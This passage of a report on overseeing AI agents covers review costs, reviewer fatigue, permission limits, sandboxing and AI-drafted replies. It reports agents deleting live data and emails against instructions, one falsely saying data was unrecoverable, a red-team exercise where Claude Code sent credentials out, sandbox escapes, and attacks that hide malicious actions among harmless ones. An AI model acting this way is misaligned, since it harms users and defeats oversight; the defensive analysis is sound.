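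McKinsey's other figures give a rough cost per review. In one example, an agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers raises the cost to between $15,000 and $20,000, so each extra customer adds about $2. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of such cases. If oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the $2, each review costs roughly $7 to $15. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it combines figures for different banking tasks.

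If each review costs $10, the retailer's break-even loss rises from $100 to $1,000. Account changes would still justify an expert's time, but a $200 refund would not. McKinsey advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler, which it considers more productive than focusing on the cost of the AI model.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions by mistake. If they refuse a share f of harmless actions and each wrongful refusal costs W, review pays only when:

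p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Suppose employees wrongly refuse 5% of good refunds, and each refusal costs $20 in complaints and repeated work. That adds $0.98 to the average cost of reviewing a refund, so the $1 gain shrinks to $0.02. A rate of 5% isn't especially pessimistic, since participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused between 8% and 14% of harmless requests.

Very rare, very large losses are a harder problem because nobody can estimate the chance of harm well enough. If an action that could lose $2 million ran 1,000 times in trials without causing harm, the true chance of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch half of the harmful cases, each review could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to about $3,000. A loss that would close the business is also worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount. For actions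 like these, a fixed limit or a ban is safer than relying on an estimate.

The rule's result also depends on whose losses are included. If the retailer counts only its own financial losses, wrongly closing a customer's account appears to cost little, even though the customer may lose access to orders, refunds and stored credit. Some of that harm can't sensibly be given a price. Where the law gives people a right to meaningful human involvement, the organisation has to provide it even if review would cost more than it saves.

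### Reviewers with limited attention

So far the catch rate has been the same for every review, but an employee who has just answered fifty prompts may be less careful with the next one. Turan models this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action at the nth review:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to fall. Up to that point, they catch every harmful action. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer catches half of harmful actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

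If the retailer's employee reviews all 100 daily actions, the average catch rate is about 0.56. On a bad day with five harmful actions scattered among the 100, the employee stops about 2.8 of them. If the employee instead reviews only the 20 actions in the two higher tiers (the replies, refunds and account changes), and these include four of the five harmful ones, the workload is within the employee's capacity. The employee then stops all four, but the fifth goes ahead without review.

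Reviewing only the 20 actions stops more harmful ones than reviewing everything only if the sorting puts more than 56% of all the harmful actions among those 20. If there are five harmful actions, at least three must be among the 20.

That break-even is based on the number of mistakes, but the retailer should care more about the amount of harm. If mistakes were equally common in every type of action, the 20 riskier actions would contain only a fifth of them, and reviewing everything would stop more mistakes, though most of those would be trivial. Using the losses in the table, and treating a look-up like a note edit, the 80 low-risk actions have a combined expected loss of $8 a day. The six refunds and two account changes have an expected loss of $224. The riskier group therefore accounts for about 97% of the expected loss, even without counting the replies.

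Under Turan's formula, an extra review can also increase the expected loss from other actions. Suppose an employee is past capacity, but their catch rate has not yet reached its floor. If they review one more note edit before the day's eight refunds and account changes, the catch rate for each of those eight actions falls by two points. The eight actions put $11,200 at risk in total, and each has a 2% chance of being harmful, so the expected loss rises by $4.48 (0.02 × 0.02 × $11,200), while reviewing the note prevents at most $0.10 of loss.

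The order of the reviews matters for the same reason. If the employee could review the 20 riskier actions before the other 80, the formula gives about 4.4 harmful actions stopped instead of 4. The extra reviews do no harm in that order, but at $1 each they cost about $180 per additional action stopped, and most of those actions would have caused only about $5 in losses. Approval prompts usually arrive in the order the agent works, so a reviewer can rarely sort them by risk. Drafts are easier to sort because they can wait.

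### The same calculation with measured catch rates

Assuming that a fresh reviewer catches everything is optimistic. The table applies the catch rates of Anthropic's testers to the retailer's bad day, using 17% for the first 50 reviews and 5% for the rest.

| Assumed catch rate | Stopped when reviewing all 100 | Stopped when reviewing the 20 riskier actions | Share of harmful actions the 20 must contain |
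|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity of 25 | 2.8 of 5 | 4 of 5 | More than 56% |
| 17%, then 5% | 0.55 of 5 | 0.68 of 5 | More than 65% |

Selective review still does better than full review, but it would stop only about one more harmful action over eight days as bad as this one. Under either policy, more than four of the five harmful actions go ahead. Better sorting can't help much, because even if the 20 reviews included all five, the employee would stop fewer than one on average.

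At catch rates like these, human review alone gives little protection, and the choice between reviewing 20 actions and reviewing 100 mostly affects cost. The retailer would get more protection from controls that work even when nobody notices the problem, such as a cap on refunds. Its own catch rates may be higher, since comparing a refund with an order is probably easier than judging a shell command. The retailer should measure them before relying on approvals for its most damaging actions.

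### Turan's simulation

Turan applied the formula to the same 125 coding-agent actions used to test agreement between reviewers. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases from 0 to 100, and an AI model scored the ambiguous ones on the same scale. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose attention declined. Turan varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through.

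Turan first left fatigue out of the analysis and assigned a penalty of 50 for allowing an action from a blocked category, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for stopping a safe one. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost every action to a person, because the AI model couldn't separate safe actions from dangerous ones reliably enough.

Adding reviewer fatigue changed the answer, and the best result then came from sending the reviewer more than a few actions but not nearly all of them. When the reviewer saw only a few, the automatic part let dangerous actions run. A reviewer who had to check nearly every action wore out and approved dangerous ones.

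| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in the simulation. Turan chose the two-point decline, the floor and the capacities, and says the pattern follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The simulation therefore shows what approval fatigue would do if it worked this way, but not whether it does. The best shares of 64 to 72% don't transfer to ordinary work either, because the cases were deliberately hard, two-thirds of them were dangerous, and Turan was the only person who labelled them.

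A second simulation modeled an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, after which its chance of success rose to about 80%, the same maximum as at the higher review rate. Sending fewer routine actions for review delays this kind of attack but doesn't prevent it.

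### Research on tired and busy reviewers

Turan credits these ideas to earlier work on learning to defer, a field that studies which cases an AI system should decide and which it should pass to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FALCON that counts how many cases a person has handled. It learns by trial and error to give the person hard cases while they are fresh and to let the AI take over as they tire, within set limits on the person's workload.

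The simulated expert improves for the first few cases, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In a test on everyday photographs, the expert began at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100%, and could fall to 40–50%. The AI alone was right about 65% of the time. Across four collections of images, FALCON was generally more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of cases went to the expert.

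The warm-up differs from Turan's formula and would mean that a reviewer's first few decisions are not their best. But Zhang and colleagues also used simulated people, with curves based on psychological research. Their experts never recover during a session and start fresh in the next, so the results don't show whether a short break helps. FALCON can also simply use the AI's label for an image when a person is tired, whereas a retailer with a tired refund approver must still decide whether to let the refund go through, delay it or send it to a colleague.

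*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that assigns fraud alerts about new bank accounts to nine simulated analysts and an AI model. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly, then chooses the assignments that minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's daily capacity. In the main setting, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant.

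DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth the researchers couldn't show that it beat assigning alerts at random. Unlike FALCON, it doesn't model fatigue. It assumes that an analyst with a capacity of 200 alerts is as accurate on the last as on the first, so someone still has to choose a capacity low enough for that to be roughly true.

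The two systems suggest a workable approach for the retailer, although neither has been tried on approval prompts. The retailer could limit how many approvals each employee handles in a shift, prioritize the actions with the highest expected loss, and pass any excess to a colleague or hold it until the next shift. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and look worse in performance reviews. They suggest also giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fairer and can reveal changes in how people judge cases.

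### Plan, midpoint or end

When an agent works in many steps, the organisation also has to decide when a person should check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) began with observations of eight people supervising agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result looked wrong, people usually checked each step from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

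When a check comes late, finding the error and redoing the work take longer, but frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. The researchers wrote a program that calculates which checkpoints give the shortest expected total time. It works backwards from the end of the task, using the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time needed to confirm, diagnose and redo that step.

One test task was an online shopping list with eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success. The chance of getting all eight right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. If the agent makes a mistake at the first step and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds at 20 seconds each. A check after the fourth step would halve that.

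Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with checks either at points the program selected or only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

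The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the agent made a mistake in every run the researchers compared. They estimate that about a third of runs would have no mistake, and in those an extra check only adds time. They also compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, and did not ask participants to approve every step.

Under this model, more reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the program placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. When some steps were more error-prone than others, the checks clustered around the error-prone steps.

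The model measures only time, however, and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a refund or a sent email. An agent that is right 99% of the time should still stop before an irreversible payment if the expected loss is large enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest future work on mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. For the retailer, this means putting the first checkpoint just before the first step it can't undo, and using the time calculation only for steps it can undo.

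Plan approval is the earliest check. Zhou and colleagues argue that early mistakes often come from badly communicated goals, which a person can spot before the work begins. Users also reject plans far more often than single actions. Salerno and colleagues add that a permission system should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Plan review is a natural time to rule out an approach, since an agent that is refused an action midway may try another route to the same result.

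A plan can't show what the agent will actually do. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what happened on the screen. In one case, the agent listed 4 July as the travel date it had chosen, but the screen showed 9 July. A later check should therefore show the real result, such as the date in the booking form or the amount in the payment, as well as the agent's account.

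Suppose the retailer asks its assistant to refund 40 customers $200 each for a recalled coffee machine. Forty separate approvals would cost $40 and bring the day's total to 60 reviews, well past one employee's capacity of 25. An employee could instead spend $10 worth of time checking the list of customers and the rule that produced it. If there is a 2% chance that the whole list is wrong and the employee would notice half the time, the review prevents $80 of loss on average. Checking the first few payments before they go out would catch some mistakes in issuing the refunds. Neither check would catch a wrong amount in the thirtieth payment, so the software should also compare every payment with the approved list.

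## Limiting what the automation can reach or change

Checking every payment against an approved list protects the retailer even when nobody is watching. Restricting what an AI system can edit extends that protection to everything the system can reach. In the expected-loss rule, better reviewers raise the catch rate, and tighter edit limits reduce the loss from a harmful action. If that loss is low enough, the action can run without approval and someone can check it later.

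Suppose the payment software on the retailer's American site lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $50 without approval but requires approval for larger ones. Reviewing a $50 refund would cost $1 and prevent an average loss of $0.50 (0.02 × 0.5 × $50), so the retailer saves money by skipping the review. But a faulty assistant could repeat the same mistake all day or split a $200 refund into four, so the software also needs a limit per order and a daily limit. With a daily limit of $300, the retailer can lose no more than $300 a day on unapproved refunds.

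For edits that staff can undo, the worst case depends on how many the assistant can make before someone notices. If the software allows 50 note edits a day and an employee checks them weekly, up to 350 notes could be wrong, at a cost of $1,750 if each costs $5. Checking daily lowers the maximum cost to $250.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for the retailer | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|
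| Read-only access | The assistant can look up orders but not alter them | It may leak what it reads, if it can also send |
| Named folders or fields | It can edit help-page text but not prices | The help page may be wrong |
| Separate test and live data | It tries new pricing rules on a copy of the catalogue | Someone may copy a mistake to the live site |
| Spending cap | $50 per refund and $300 a day | Small losses may add up to the cap |
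| Expiring credentials | A digital key to a supplier's system works for one hour | It may do damage within the hour |
| Sandbox | Programs it runs can't reach customer records | It may damage files inside the sandbox |
| Version history | Staff can restore last week's help page | Customers may have acted on the wrong page |

Version history doesn't prevent anything, but it makes many mistakes cheap to repair. The other limits stop an action altogether or reduce its effect.

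Access controls can be more specific than read or write. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, offers three settings for a folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also describes giving each session its own credential with reduced permissions, which the company can cancel without cancelling the user's. It argues that an agent with read-only access to a database can be used far more widely than one that can change live records.

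A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, while one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system and escape the sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces both limits, including on any program that a command starts. The limits therefore apply to a setup script even if the reviewer didn't know what it contained.

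### A coding assistant in a project folder

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix an error on the retailer's checkout page. The assistant may change anything in the project folder but needs approval to change anything outside it.

1. The developer saves a version of the whole project, including unfinished work.
2. The assistant reads the code to find the error. This needs no approval because it changes nothing.
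3. It edits three files in the project folder. These edits also run freely, since the developer can compare them with the saved version and undo them.
4. It runs the project's tests inside a sandbox, where they can write only to the project folder and connect only to approved sites.
5. It tries to download a software package from a site that isn't on the approved list. The sandbox stops the connection and asks the developer.
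6. It tries to change a settings file in the developer's home folder, which also needs clearance.
7. The developer reads one comparison of all the changes to the project and decides which to keep.

The developer answers two prompts, both about something unusual. A tool that required approval for every edit and command would have added at least four more, for the three edits and the tests. Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar boundary.

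The arrangement works only if version control has a copy of everything. It normally records a change only when someone saves a version, and developers often set it to ignore some files. If the assistant overwrites an hour of work that the developer hasn't yet saved as a version, the developer can't get it back, which is why the first step matters.

Some files in a project, such as settings that determine which programs start automatically, also have effects outside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can run all of Claude Code inside a separate sandbox program that blocks changes to several such files by default. The saved versions need protection too, because backups that the agent can delete don't make its actions reversible. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups with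 a single request.

### How much sandboxing reduces prompts

The 84% fall in permission prompts that Wang and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's October 2025 article and covers only the company's internal use. With the same reduction, a programmer who answered 200 prompts a day would answer 32. At 33 seconds each, that would take about 18 minutes a day instead of nearly two hours.

The evidence behind the figure is thin. Anthropic doesn't give the number of employees, the period or the method of comparison, and it repeats the figure in a later article without adding these details. Its staff may also be better than most at configuring a sandbox for their own product. A team whose work constantly needs outside services would probably see a smaller fall.

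Anthropic says the reduction was safe, but the figure is for prompts, not harmful actions. Yan's experiment showed that people don't necessarily read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. The stronger argument for sandboxing is that its limits still apply when people don't read the prompts carefully.

### Limits that exist only in an instruction

Many users set limits by telling the AI system what not to do. Two well-documented incidents show how this can fail.

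In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The project was under a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems, but the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making unauthorised changes to code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

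SaaStr considers the shared database the biggest problem. The preview and live versions of its app used the same data, which its team had never imagined, so a mistake during development could destroy real records.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature as including database changes. Anyone repairing this kind of damage should therefore check the recovery options themselves rather than rely on the agent's account.

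Replit responded by separating development data from live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the separation would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as starting in a test version. According to Replit's current documentation, the published app and the editor use separate databases, so later development changes don't directly modify live data. People can still publish faulty code, or copy unsuitable test data into the live app when they first publish it.

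The second incident, which Yan cites, happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compacted (shortened) the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

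A screenshot shows that Yue told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while the deletions continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

Lemkin's instructions failed even though he had repeated them many times, while Yue's failed because they had disappeared from the text the model was working with. Better wording would not reliably prevent either failure. Yue's agent could have made the suggestions she asked for with read-only access to her email, which would not have let it delete anything. For Lemkin, a separate test database would have kept the deletion away from live data.

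Both accounts rely heavily on what the users posted, and two incidents can't show how often agents ignore instructions, but they do show that an instruction can't guarantee a limit on losses. An instruction is still worth giving because it may make a bad action less likely, but the retailer should work out its worst case as if the assistant had never received it.

Enforced limits also help when the instruction itself is harmful. In an internal security exercise, Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request hidden in ordinary-looking work. Claude Code sent login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on what the user wanted would not have caught the request, because it seemed to come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would reliably stop this.

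### Reusing an approval within set bounds

Fixed limits are hard to choose when nobody knows beforehand which files or recipients a task will need. Li and colleagues built a program called Conleash that gradually sets an agent's limits based on the user's approvals. Conleash sits between the agent and its tools and describes each request by what it can access, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect the action has, such as reading or deleting.

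An earlier approval covers a new request only if the request is no wider than the approval in any of these respects. Li and colleagues write this as φ ⊑ φ′, where φ is the new request and φ′ is the approved boundary. If no approval covers the request, Conleash asks the user and offers permissions of different widths. For example, if a user allows searches in a sales folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the whole home folder triggers one. An ordinary "always allow" permission for the search tool would cover both.

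Conleash also lets users write rules that no approval can override, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. It blocks any action that would break one of these rules, without asking the user.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents daily. Before the test, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss them. Each person did three tasks with Conleash and three with ordinary permissions that covered a whole tool. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. With Conleash, 41.9% of the agent's tool calls ran without a new prompt because an earlier approval covered them.

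The 13.3% is surprisingly low for a group in which most people said they used "always allow" to get rid of prompts. Perhaps they do so only occasionally, or were more careful because researchers were recording them. The 41.9% depends on how repetitive the tasks were, and four of the six deliberately included a request that went beyond the earlier permission. More repetitive everyday work could produce fewer prompts. The results show that people can use narrower permissions, but they are a poor guide to how many prompts a company would avoid, because the study had so few participants and recruited them through university departments' mailing lists and LinkedIn.

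Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. Conleash detected 278 (95.5%) of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission, while ordinary "always allow" permissions detected none. The researchers defined the limits of each permission themselves, using the same concepts as Conleash, so the test favoured it. A call that goes beyond a permission may also be harmless, such as opening a second folder that the task needs.

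Conleash uses an AI model to describe each request, which took 4.7 seconds per call in the test. Without saved results, the retailer's 100 daily actions would add almost eight minutes of waiting a day. If the model describes a request wrongly, Conleash may miss a crossing or ask the user needlessly. Its rules can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", and it couldn't turn vague instructions like "don't touch my photos" into rules.

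### What limits cost

Someone has to set up and maintain the limits. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Its separate sandbox program blocks all network access until the user lists the necessary sites and folders. If its settings file is missing, it starts with its defaults, so a successful start doesn't prove that the organisation's own limits are in force.

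Limits can also cover less than users expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Claude Code's file-editing tools and connections to other services run outside it. A retailer that assumed the sandbox covered every action would underestimate the worst damage the automation could do.

Some work fails because access limits block a file or site that the agent legitimately needs. Stronger isolation can bring other problems. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved part of the program outside the virtual machine. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside it, so Anthropic let administrators collect records afterwards, which are less useful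 than live monitoring.

When a limit makes a task fail, users have a reason to widen the automation's access. Someone with a deadline may grant access to a whole drive because one folder was missing, much as programmers grant very broad standing permissions to avoid harmless prompts. An organisation can reduce this by letting a named person add one folder or site quickly while preventing users from removing the limit themselves. Claude Code's built-in sandbox allows this kind of central control. If a company instead gives developers a standard isolated environment, they can still run the agent elsewhere unless the company's device management stops them.

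The person asked to approve an exception must be able to judge it. Anthropic relies on developers to understand commands in Claude Code, but it doesn't expect the same of office workers using Cowork. For users without that expertise, it recommends a fixed boundary that administrators set. The retailer's customer-service staff can judge whether a refund matches an order, but they shouldn't have to decide whether a program may read a system folder.

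An agent can still do harm within its permitted scope. An agent that can edit a project can introduce an error into it, and one that can read customer data may leak it through any connection the sandbox permits. Approving a site also approves everything the agent can do there. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher showed that files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own approved service and end up in someone else's account. The company now also checks whose credentials each request carries. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so a sandbox reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of damage outside it.

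### Choosing the first scope and widening it

The retailer should base the assistant's initial access on what the work requires. It can run the assistant on test data for a week, log its activity, and list the records and fields it used for tasks that employees judged correct. The retailer should then exclude anything convenient but unnecessary. For instance, summarizing an inbox requires no permission to delete, and replying about a late parcel requires only that customer's order, not the whole database. The trial should include realistic volumes, since Yue's small test inbox did not reveal what would happen with the real one.

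For each remaining permission, the retailer should calculate the most it could lose before the next check if every permitted action went wrong. If that loss is unacceptable, it can tighten the limit, check more often or keep the approval prompt. It should also try restoring a deleted record before relying on version history, because an untested backup may not work.

Repeated requests at the boundary are a reason to consider widening the scope, but somebody should first examine a sample carefully. Suppose the retailer wants to raise the limit for refunds without approval from $50 to $150. At the original error rate of 2%, reviewing a $150 refund prevents an average loss of $1.50, which is more than the $1 the review costs. If an employee compares 300 such refunds with their orders and finds no bad ones, the true error rate is probably no higher than about 1%. Review would then prevent an average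 loss of at most $0.75, less than it costs, so the retailer could raise the limit. If the daily total stays capped at $300, the most the retailer could lose in a day wouldn't change.

It is safer to widen one limit at a time and to give temporary access an end date, so that permissions from finished projects don't accumulate. The retailer should recalculate the worst case whenever the automation gets a new tool, runs on a different model or takes a harmful action within its scope. Until it has done so, it can return to the narrower scope and accept a few more approval prompts.

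## Letting the automation draft but not release

Limiting an assistant's access doesn't stop it from writing a bad email. An assistant that can write only to the customer who asked about a late parcel can still promise that customer the wrong delivery date. With draft-only output, the assistant writes the whole reply but can't send it. An employee reads the draft, corrects any mistakes and sends it.

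### One decision on finished work

To answer the customer, the retailer's assistant might look up the order, check the courier's website, write a reply and send it. If every action needed approval, an employee would answer four prompts, three of them before there was a reply to read. If the assistant can do everything except send the email, the employee makes one decision with the finished text on screen, and can rewrite a bad sentence instead of rejecting the whole email.

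The assistant's account should have no permission to send, because an instruction to wait can get lost, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. That restriction covers only sending. If the assistant reserves a replacement parcel while preparing the reply, deleting the draft doesn't cancel the reservation, so reserving parcels needs its own limit.

With delayed release, the software shows the finished reply and sends it after, say, ten minutes unless someone cancels. A reply that nobody reads therefore goes out, whereas an unread draft would stay in the folder. Suppose employees notice half of the faulty replies they read, but read only 30% of replies before the time runs out. They would then catch 15% of faulty replies (0.5 × 0.3), compared with 50% if they read every reply.

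With delayed release, no customer waits longer than ten minutes, so it suits messages where lateness does more harm than a mistake that a second message can correct, such as a notice that a courier will arrive this afternoon. The timer should run only while someone is on shift. When a person must release each draft, however, a customer may wait all weekend for a reply that was ready on Friday, so the software should pass an unreleased draft to a colleague after a set time.

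### AI-drafted replies to patients

Much of the evidence on drafts comes from hospitals. Several American health systems use an AI model to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply.

Clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed software logs from 75 health professionals in New York City between October 2023 and August 2024. These professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20%.

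AI drafts shortened the time clinicians took to reply to patient portal messages by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The software drafted an answer to every message, but 80% of messages got no reply. For every 100 messages, the drafts therefore save 400 seconds across 20 replies, and clinicians would lose all of that time if they spent just five seconds looking at each of the 80 unneeded drafts.

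Earlier trials had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In a 2024 trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, primary-care doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. Garcia and colleagues (2024) found no change in reading or writing time among 162 clinicians, but scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. Those scores came from a survey of only 73 clinicians, and people who liked the drafts may have been more likely to respond.

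*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports the same pattern: use was low, time savings were inconsistent, and clinicians often felt less burdened. The relief may be real, since correcting a text can be less tiring than starting one. But hospitals shouldn't count on drafting software to free up staff hours.

Hu and colleagues review a 2024 simulation by Chen and colleagues that used 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Editing gives some protection. In a study by Afshar and colleagues (2024), also in the review, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, so few could have reached patients with every mistake intact.

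An edited draft can still contain a wrong dose in a sentence the clinician didn't change. Usage logs don't show how often this happens, so to find out, a hospital has to put known errors into drafts and count how many of those errors clinicians correct.

### What a draft leaves out

Reading a draft is a good way to find a wrong statement but a poor way to notice a missing one. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They used two measures:

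recall = matching content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

precision = matching content ÷ all content in the draft

Suppose a doctor would write five sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match. Recall is 40% and precision is 20%, and the doctor would have to delete eight sentences and add three.

On 300 real patient messages, replies drafted by models without special training averaged 26% recall and 7% precision. A clinician who wanted to send exactly the reference reply would have to write about three-quarters of it and delete nearly all of the draft. Training the models on the hospital's past conversations raised precision to 15% but cut recall to 16%.

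These averages cover three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so larger ones may do better. Each comparison also relies on a single reply, which a paid expert clinician wrote without the usual time pressure. A busy doctor would accept many sentences that differ from what they would have written, so the scores probably overstate the editing needed in practice.

The omissions are more worrying than the scores. The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information, such as whether they had been taking their antibiotic regularly. A draft can be polite and accurate without that question, and nothing in it shows that the question is missing.

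Heavy editing can also take longer than writing from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) draws this conclusion from the research. In Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI*, Timothy Burdick, a member of the Dartmouth team, gives the example of a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message. The same article says the team's method of adapting models to doctors' style could save an hour or two a day. If each draft saved 20 seconds, a doctor would have to answer 180 messages to save one hour, so the claim depends on much better drafts than the ones in New York.

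Using a different system can improve the drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages. They preferred replies from two systems managed by the institution to drafts from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, and thought they would need less editing. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. The clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical advice, and the study measured how much editing they expected to do, not how long the editing took.

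Drafts also appear to influence what the reviewer writes, a form of anchoring. Doctors can resist it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the report of Tai-Seale's trial, includes a 103-word draft and the 59-word reply the doctor sent instead. But replies in the trial became longer overall, and doctors tended to keep the drafts' pleasantries. In Chen's simulation, doctors' replies became more consistent when they worked from drafts. These findings don't show that doctors copied mistakes, and more consistent replies may be an improvement.

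### Code changes waiting to be merged

Programmers worked with drafts long before AI. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which joins the shared code only when someone merges it. AI tools now write many pull requests, and the records show how much review these receive.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared proposed changes in more than 2,000 open-source projects. Among merged changes that people made with an AI agent, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone except their creator or an AI bot, compared with 19.8% of merged changes made without AI. The gap was widest for contributors with no earlier code in the project. Projects merged these newcomers' AI-assisted changes after an average of 0.18 days (about four hours), compared with 3.68 days for newcomers' changes made without AI.

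A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change. The human co-author may have checked it before submitting, and whoever merged it may have read it without commenting. Gao and colleagues suspect that many AI-assisted changes involved easy tasks, but they didn't test this.

Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code when an AI agent submitted it under its own account. Projects turned down nearly half of these changes, and fewer than 2% of the merged ones had no human feedback. Perhaps a person's name on a change reassures reviewers that someone has already checked it.

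*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. Output doubled, and review changed as well.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
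| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

AI use doesn't explain all of the doubling. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, because the company's total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5.

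The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the target was based on merged changes, which gave everyone a reason to approve quickly.

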